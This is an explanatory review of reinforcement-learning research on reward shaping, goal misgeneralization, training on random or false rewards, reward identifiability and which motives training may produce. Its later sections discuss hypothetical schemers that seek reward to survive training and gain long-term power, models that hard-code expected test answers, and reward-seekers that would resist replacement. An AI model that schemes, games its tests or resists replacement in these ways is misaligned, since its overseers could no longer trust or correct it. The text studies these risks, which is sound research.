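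Developers can also make the physics easier. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, explored this in simulation, two years after the bicycle experiments. The altered environment gradually became the original one. Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping in Practice*, tried the idea on a real robot leg that had to learn to hop fast. Its reward was its average speed, or zero if it landed in a way that could damage it. The policy had only two settings, so the researchers could map which combinations earned any reward at all:

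| Weight of the robot | Share of settings that earned some reward |
|---|---|
| 415 g | 46% |
| 505 g | 25% |
| 600 g (full weight) | 20% |

A lighter robot was therefore more likely to find something to learn from. But the settings that worked best at 415 grams earned almost no reward at full weight, so moving straight to full weight could have left the robot with nothing to improve on. The researchers added the middle stage to avoid this.

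The easier stages changed only which policies the robot was likely to find, not which policy was best, because training ended at full weight with the same reward. This safeguard depends on the last stage being representative of the situations the finished system will face.

### When practice makes two goals look the same

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In most of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always goes to the corner does as well in those mazes as one that looks for cheese. The two goals lead to different behavior only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

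Let α be the share of mazes that distinguish the intended goal from seeking the corner. If the best possible return in a maze is at most 1, a mouse that perfectly pursues the corner loses at most α per maze on average, or 0.01 when α is 1 per cent. The paper's first theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε and training stops anywhere within ε of the best average return, the result can be a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal after training. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

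Researchers usually draw mazes at random from a fixed distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead study choosing them by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. For the corner-seeking mouse, regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is somewhere else. An adversary that looks for high regret therefore keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. An adversary that looked only for low returns might choose mazes where the cheese is unreachable, which would teach the mouse nothing.

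The second theorem concerns *minimax regret*, which means making the agent's worst-case regret across mazes as small as possible. An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in every maze, so this minimum is zero. An agent within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes it meets later. If the agent can't see the whole maze, the bound rises by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid.

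### How well regret works in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds:

- **Cheese in the Corner** is the maze with the mouse.
- **Cheese on a Dish** normally puts the cheese and a dish in the same place, so the mouse might learn to go to the dish.
- **Keys and Chests** has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary training levels but 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. An agent that values keys for their own sake will collect far more than it can use.

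The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent and compared random selection with two regret-based methods. One stores and replays high-regret levels. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to these levels. The researchers estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate treats the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level as the best possible. The other calculates the true maximum with a program written for each grid world, which a developer usually couldn't do.

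With random selection, agents learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the goals. Cheese on a Dish needed only 1 per cent, similar to the 2 per cent that was enough in earlier work on the game CoinRun. The agents that failed still moved competently and scored well on the wrong goal.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method taught the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with even fewer. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. With estimated regret, it did worse than random selection in Keys and Chests. An agent seldom gets a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate of the best possible return was too low and the adversary failed to select the distinguishing levels.

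The method also needs the space of possible levels to include distinguishing levels, which expose the wrong goal, though the developer does not have to know which wrong goal to look for. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it could not help when the share of distinguishing levels was zero. In a further test, a version that could create such levels sometimes prevented the failure even then.

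The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. An intentionally wrong reward can break this assumption. If circling is rewarded, regret is high wherever the agent fails to circle, and the adversary will train it to circle everywhere. Selecting tasks by regret makes an agent pursue the rewarded goal more reliably, so it helps only to the extent that the developer wants that goal.

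### Which of these can install a different goal?

An auxiliary prediction loss is the least direct influence because it never makes another goal more rewarding, but it could still make one easier to learn. If a mouse's features record its position accurately but blur small objects, "go to the corner" is easier to learn than "go to the cheese". The experiments with image reconstruction and the robot arm show that an extra loss can worsen performance that depends on the learned features, but they don't directly test whether it makes another goal easier to learn.

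Terms that reward randomness, brevity or closeness to a reference model change which policy is best. The developer can often calculate the new best policy, as in the example with 10 per cent right answers, and can reduce the term's weight if the drawbacks are too great. A length penalty might leave the model with a habit of stopping early, while the reference penalty mostly preserves habits the model already had.

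Even when the reward is exactly right, a narrow curriculum can train an agent to pursue a coherent but wrong goal competently. This is also the hardest of these effects to notice from training results, because a mouse that has learned to seek the corner can still get a nearly perfect score.

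## What do language models learn from random or false rewards?

In 2025, researchers trained language models with rewards that had nothing to do with the right answer, and some of the models still scored much higher on mathematics tests.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The experiments used *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, which is the usual name for the loop of sampling several answers to each question and reinforcing the correct ones. An automatic checker gives an answer 1 if its final result matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and training reinforces the answers that did better than their group's average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checkers, give the formula that a popular algorithm called GRPO uses:

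A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and A_i is its *advantage*. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

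### Better mathematics from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with progressively worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, without the reference-model penalty. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

| Reward | Which answers earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
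|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | Those that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the answer box | 13.8 |

To test incorrect labels, the researchers kept only the questions on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. The model still solved far more problems after training. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. The model also has to finish its work and state a readable answer to match any label, so the reward partly acts as a format reward.

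Random rewards helped Qwen whether the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. Among other model families, OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random ones. Even for Qwen, the effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the model's training data. Correct rewards clearly did best there, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

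### Python that never runs

Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code. It did so in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent.

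If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5 per cent, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. Experiments suggest that the habit itself helped cause the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, while the same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When the researchers withheld the format reward from any answer containing the word "python", the reward stopped helping Qwen. Incorrect labels still helped under this restriction, so they must also have encouraged something else, possibly less repetition.

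With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. So two training runs can produce similar benchmark gains while changing the model in different ways.

### A starting score that was too low

Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers measured the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven papers on this kind of training with scores from standard evaluations, and found that most of the papers had reported them too low. According to Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a note on the paper by Shao and colleagues, the starting score in that paper should have been about 64.3 per cent instead of 49.4. Measured from 64.3, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. These figures are rough because the evaluations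 used different prompts.

The model is extremely sensitive to prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt with meaningless filler text added raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. A training method can therefore appear to teach mathematics when it mainly helps the model handle an unsuitable prompt.

### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

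A better baseline makes the gain smaller, but it doesn't explain how random rewards could push a model in any consistent direction. Even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, that doesn't explain it either, because with random rewards most of the penalised answers are correct too, and the two effects cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues proposed that *clipping* prevents them from cancelling completely. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, and clipping limits how far these updates can move the model. For each token, let R be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximises

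min(R · A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is the answer's advantage, ε is 0.2, and "clip" replaces R with the nearest value between 0.8 and 1.2. The argument then goes as follows:

1. While R is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages both count, so random ones cancel on average.
2. When R rises above 1.2, positive advantages no longer have any effect, but negative ones do. The average push is downwards.
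3. When R falls below 0.8, only positive advantages have an effect, so the average push is upwards.
4. A token that had a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never pushes this token back down.
5. A token that had a probability of 0.02 crosses the upper limit at 0.024, so clipping soon reverses any increase.

Over many updates, tokens that were already likely should become more likely, and unlikely ones less likely. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python, and its answers are more often correct when it does. In a model whose existing tendencies are less helpful, the same process would either not help or make the model worse.

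To test this, the researchers removed clipping in three ways. Random rewards then gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, although results varied greatly between runs and some runs improved by chance. Lambert, who worked on the study, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the team had hoped for this result.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, came to the opposite conclusion. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and removing it often improved the score. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because a small correction in a consistent direction adds up over time, while larger random changes cancel out.

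The two groups used different prompts, which could explain some of the disagreement. Both saw at least some runs improve without clipping, so clipping can't be necessary for a gain, but whether it makes a gain more likely is unsettled. Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper.

### Had the model already seen the test?

A simpler possibility is that the model had memorised the benchmark. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem's text and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the rest of the text for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems, and answered 53.6 per cent correctly from the partial text alone. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model could complete any of them. This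 is strong evidence of *contamination*, meaning that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 problems.

Contamination alone doesn't show that random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers. Wu and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, and trained the model on those with 5 or 10 steps. The answers were often long decimals that the model would almost never get exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

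r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + 10⁻⁶), 1),

where a is the model's answer and b the right one. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which paid more for worse answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

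Wu and colleagues accept the clipping argument but think clipping strengthens recall of memorised answers, not the habit of writing Python. Their experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the problems they tested are not only new but also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. The new problems involve long decimal arithmetic, where a helpful habit may make less difference.

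### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of memorization in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As they trained the model with incorrect labels, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, meaning it got better at predicting them, even though its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

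The researchers then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one at different layers and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge, restored more than copying that of the attention heads. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening selected neurons, they could raise or lower the score on contaminated benchmarks. Llama showed no comparable pattern.

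This is the best evidence that memory contributes to Qwen's gains, but the study can't show how much. It counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so the count would include any questions the model solved through better reasoning or formatting. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

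### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues doubt that random rewards help only by making a model recall problems it has already seen, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and possibly contaminated model, did not achieve similar gains. A stronger Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although without clipping its training broke down around step 150. Contamination might still have helped, since both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of it on this benchmark.

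They propose that what matters is how many of the model's answers are already correct. If n of G answers are correct, a random reward deprives the correct answers of an average total of

n(G − n)/G

in reward above the group's mean, compared with a perfect checker. For a group of 16, this loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Stronger models should therefore suffer less from random rewards, and their scores should fluctuate less during training.

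The formula does not explain why scores go up. A perfect checker would give the correct answers a total of exactly n(G − n)/G above the mean. Random rewards remove this whole signal on average, however strong the model is. A strong model loses less because it had less to gain from the signal.

### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the strength explanation directly. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from shortly before and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a stage that adds carefully selected data. They had each version write a set of answers, assigned each answer a random reward once, and trained both versions on both sets. Within each set, the two versions therefore learned from the same answers and rewards.

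| Who wrote the answers | Which version trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

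The later version gained more from either set, so the gains depend on the learner's state and not only on how many correct answers happen to earn a reward. Contamination can't fully explain the gains, because the test used newly generated arithmetic problems.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced every question with random tokens. A version of OLMo-2 that started at 20.5 per cent reached up to 68.5 per cent when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, it never got above 23 per cent. The instruction apparently brought out mathematical behaviour that random updates could strengthen.

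Mao and colleagues propose using random-reward training to probe what a model is nearly able to do. Probes are usually trained on the right answers, so they may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has already learned. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. They found three stages across OLMo-2's training. Early on, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still helped little. From mid-training on, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

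The highest scores come from picking the best of 16 or 32 runs by accuracy. This requires the answer key, so choosing the run reintroduces information about correctness. The average scores avoid this problem and are much lower.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

Most real checkers are only partly wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe how much of the signal survives if a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ⁻, in both cases at random. The useful signal shrinks by a factor of

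J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A coin-toss reward has ρ⁺ = ρ⁻ = 0.5, so J is 0 and the theory predicts aimless drift. Flipping 40 per cent of rewards leaves J at 0.2, which should slow learning but not stop it. In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent flipped, which the formula does not predict.

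Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test on arithmetic tasks in which accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python". Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics when Shao and colleagues rewarded it only for using that word. Such a reward teaches the model to use the word, and the effect on accuracy depends on what else the model does when it uses it.

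### Which controls show what the reward taught

A rising benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what it was rewarded for. Training on incorrect labels rewarded the model for specific mistakes, yet it made fewer mistakes afterwards. Researchers who train on a false reward to study the bad habits it teaches have the same problem, since a change in behaviour may have little to do with what they rewarded.

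The most direct control is a second training run with the same model, questions and settings but random rewards. If the real reward does no better, its content probably didn't cause the improvement. The *Spurious Rewards* paper recommends such runs as a routine check. One random-reward run is not enough, because results vary so much between runs. The difference between the gains from real and random rewards is only a rough estimate of how much the model learned from the real reward's content. It was 7.7 points on MATH-500, but Qwen's changing use of Python shows that the two kinds of training can reach similar scores by changing the model's behavior in different ways.

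A fresh benchmark helps rule out memorization. Its problems should be written or generated after the model's training data was collected, and resemble the old ones closely enough that novelty is the only important difference. The developer should also try several prompts on the untrained model to avoid mistaking better formatting for better reasoning.

Repeating the experiment with a second model family shows whether the effect depends on behavior that one model already had before training. Shao and colleagues tried two recent methods that need little or no correct feedback, one of which trains on a single example. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve others.

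## Why does good behaviour in training not reveal the goal?

A model can behave perfectly throughout training while pursuing the wrong goal, like the mouse that learned to seek the corner. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of each level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles.

### The coin at the end of the level

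In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Reaching a coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. This reward matched what the designers wanted, but in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

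The success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment, with the same amount of training, in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

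When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of each level could find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese was always in a region near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make that region quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

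### Which wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent may have learned to run right, but it could also have learned to seek the wall beside the coin. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The agent also had a second network, called a *critic*, which estimated the value of each situation during training. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had thus produced two different substitutes for the coin, one in the network that chose actions and one in the critic.

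In another experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the result depended on which feature was easier for the network to learn.

A substitute can also be easier to learn because the agent encounters it more often. This may explain the agent's behaviour in Langosco and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests, where only opening chests earned a reward. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Collecting keys had been a good intermediate goal in training, like the intermediate rewards that designers add deliberately.

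To distinguish such behaviour from confusion, the researchers simulated paths through a grid and calculated the probability that the agent was heading for some square rather than following a fixed rule without a goal. The probability was 0.9999 when the agent went to where the goal had been in training, and 0.0674 when it wandered at random until it met a memorised route. But it was also 0.9999 for an agent heading for the correct goal, so a high probability shows that an agent is pursuing a goal but not whether that goal is the correct one.

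### Different rewards with the same best policy

Working out a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. A basic difficulty, identified by Ng and Russell (2000) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that a large set of rewards always fits the same behaviour. For example, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy does equally well under it. Positive rescaling and potential-based bonuses, as explained earlier, add more candidates.

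Adding a constant to the reward at every step also preserves the best policy, but only if the task never ends. In the earlier two-state task, reaching the goal gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. With an extra 1 per step, going straight to the goal is worth 4.6, but going back and forth forever is worth 10.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains. In a given environment, a new reward R′ has the same best policies as the old one if and only if there is a function Ψ, assigning a number to each state, such that

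E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly for the actions that were best under the old reward. Ψ is then the best achievable return under the new reward.

This condition determines which actions are mistakes but not how bad they are. In the two-state task, if Ψ is zero everywhere, R′ could give 0 for each move towards the goal and either −1 or −1,000 for moving back. The best policy never moves back, so watching it does not reveal which of these rewards it maximises.

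An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than one that never does. If the observer knows that the agent makes mistakes exponentially less often the more reward they lose, the observer can infer from each mistake's frequency how much reward it loses. Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer still cannot detect two kinds of change to the reward function, potential-based changes and changes that preserve the average reward of each action.

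The second kind matters when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either room averages 1, and so does a reward of 101 in the red room and −99 in the blue one. If the action later leads to the blue room 90 per cent of the time, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages −79. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if enough actions have different effects in the new environment, the reward inferred from the old one could favour almost any behaviour there.

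### What a developer can and cannot detect

Some reward distortions can be harmless even though no behavioural test could reveal them. If a system learned to value a reward distorted only by rescaling or potential-based shaping, and pursued it perfectly with the same discount factor, it would act as the developer intended in every environment.

Other distortions match the true objective only under training conditions, so watching the agent for longer under those conditions doesn't show which goal it learned. The developer has to create situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

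Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that observing an agent in different environments can, in principle, work well for identifying its reward. They distinguish superficial ambiguity, such as rescaling, from ambiguity that exists only because the observer has seen too few environments. If the observer can choose any environment, the number of environments needed to identify the reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. This result assumes that the agent acts optimally for its own goal in each environment, which real systems often don't.

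### If the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They write about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They split a policy into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any reward there is some planner that produces exactly that behaviour.

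An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun might therefore

- value the end of the level and plan well,
- value the coin but plan as if it were always at the end,
- value nothing and run right regardless, or
- value staying away from the end but always choose the worst action for that purpose.

More test levels cannot settle the matter, because the observer can adjust the planner to fit whatever the agent does in them.

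Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out the last one, even though it sounds absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, "values nothing and follows this policy" is among the simplest explanations, because it requires little more than a description of the policy. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one. The observer therefore needs extra assumptions, which behaviour can't supply, about how the agent plans or what it values.

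If two explanations fit everything an agent would ever do, they predict the same actions, so we can predict its behaviour without knowing which is right. But their predictions can differ once someone changes the planner, for instance by giving the agent better information. An agent that wants the coin but is mistaken about where it is will then get better at reaching it, while an agent that wants to reach the end will not. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a similar case with a language model that writes the expected test answers directly into its code. Training may have taught the model to aim for this, or to believe falsely that developers want it. If developers convince the model that they don't want it, only a model with the false belief should stop.

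### Motives in a causal graph

Mallen and Shlegeris also ask which of the many possible motives training is likely to produce. They think of a model as containing many *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning gives a pattern more influence when the actions it promotes lead to reward. So the patterns most likely to have influence at the end of training are those that promote actions that increase their own influence.

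Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. A simplified version of their causal graph is

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence on the deployed model → long-term effects

A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. That outcome can be anywhere on the graph. Three kinds of motive can earn as much reward as training allows:

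- **Reward-seekers** aim for the reward itself.
- **Schemers** aim for something further along, such as long-term power. They seek reward because they need to survive training and be deployed in order to get it.
- **Mixtures of narrow motives** aim for earlier steps, such as passing tests or pleasing the reward model. With the right combination, the model gets full reward without any motive that concerns reward.

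The developer's intended motive is missing from this list because rewards are usually flawed. Suppose 95 of 100 programming tasks have correct tests, while the other 5 have faulty tests that only a wrong program can pass. Passing earns a reward of 1. A model that always writes the program the user asked for earns 0.95 on average, while a reward-seeker, a schemer and a model with an extra habit of satisfying faulty tests can all earn 1. All four models behave alike on the 95 tasks with correct tests, so training selects against the intended motive only on the other 5.

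### Why the intended motive may survive anyway

Training does not necessarily produce the motive that would score highest. Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to updating a belief, where the outcome depends on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, and training can't reinforce a trick the model never tries. Developers can raise the starting probability of the intended motive by describing it clearly and training the model on good examples.

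One goal that works in every task may be simpler for a network to represent than many separate habits, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Schemers are also favoured because far more long-term goals would lead to scheming than there are ways to be a reward-seeker. On the other hand, acting on habit is faster than reasoning about reward, which favours habits. A schemer also has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal. If training only requires it to get reward, this extra step may disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. Nobody knows how much weight each of these arguments deserves, so the model is more useful for organising the possibilities than for estimating how likely each one is.

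Developers also test their models and retrain or discard those that behave badly. This selects against motives that show up in tests, but a schemer has a reason to pass the tests, so careless selection could favour scheming.

Mallen and Shlegeris note that any behaviour can also count as a mixture of narrow motives, each for doing exactly what the model does in one context. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same construction, a reward that gives 1 for whatever action the policy takes. To make a prediction with a mixture, a researcher has to specify the motives before seeing how the model behaves in a new situation.

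Mallen and Shlegeris also accept that their approach is of little use if a model's motives depend heavily on the order of events in training. For example, a model penalised early for a trick might never try a subtler version that would have succeeded.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reinforces whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and that the system need not come to value reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward over completing the task when it can't do both.

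His example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a human presses a button to reinforce its behaviour. During training, the robot's network processes information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens computations about those. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, since training never reinforced computations about the button. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot would then put away less rubbish.

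Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but most humans do not make fitness their main aim. Turner also cites reward shaping as a prominent counterexample to the idea that a reward function lists what the designer ultimately wants.

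Turner's argument is strongest for an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns about the reward late in training. A language model learns about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about them early enough for training to reinforce those thoughts. Turner left this case open in his essay, and he has since said that he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

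Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues for taking reward-seeking seriously because reward is a single goal that works across all of training, and a system can pursue it without reasoning about distant consequences. The same reasons apply to some closely related goals. A system might seek the reward for the whole episode, the return that follows a single action, or influence on the deployed model. A system that seeks the episode's reward might openly misbehave if the reward were large enough, even if its developers would then not deploy it. One that seeks influence on the deployed model would give up the reward to avoid being replaced. Redwood Research sees signs of motives resembling reward-seeking in some current models, but considers it far from certain that any of these goals will become dominant.

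Another view is that the result of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on what the model was like beforehand. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training strengthens strategies that the model already tends to try. The experiments with random rewards fit this view, since the same uninformative signal improved Qwen models and left others unchanged or worse. But those experiments measured skills and habits, so they are only indirect evidence about motives.

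### What each view predicts for a deliberately wrong reward

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on tests with a known loophole and later closes it. The three views lead to different expectations:

| View | What the loophole teaches | What happens after the developer closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reinforces whatever led to it | A habit of using this loophole and perhaps similar ones, if the model found it | The habit may persist until further training weakens it |
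| Systems learn to seek reward | A habit of working out what the grader rewards | The model drops the old trick and looks for another |
| Pretraining largely fixes motives | A stronger form of what the model already tended to do | The result depends more on the starting model than on the loophole |

The same differences apply to a curiosity bonus. If Turner is right, the bonus could leave a lasting taste for novelty, as Byrnes fears. A reward-seeker would lose interest in novelty once it learned the bonus had ended, but it would keep looking for ways to exploit the next reward. A developer who removed the bonus and saw the exploration stop might conclude that training had left no unwanted drive, but a reward-seeker would also stop exploring.

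When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks reward behaves the same way as a model with the intended goal, as Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes. Tests therefore have to make the two goals conflict.

### When might reward-seeking emerge?

These views could each be right under different conditions. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to explore which conditions favour reward-seeking. In each training environment, the model either reasons about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to that environment. Its average reward is

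p · s + (1 − p) · l

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on local skills.

Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and succeeds 60% of the time when it does. In the other 999, it uses local skills and succeeds 30% of the time. Training makes reasoning about reward more common because it works better, but it also improves the local skills because the model uses them so often. If the local skills become equally successful while reasoning about reward is still rare, it loses its advantage and stays rare. If reasoning about reward becomes common quickly enough, reward-seeking becomes the model's main approach.

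The number of environments can determine whether reward-seeking develops before local skills. The toy model assumes that a tendency to reason about reward transfers well from one environment to another, while local skills hardly transfer. With 100 environments, an attempt at reward-seeking in any one of them can then strengthen it in all of them, but skill in one environment does little for the other 99. Above some critical number of environments, reward-seeking develops first in the toy model.

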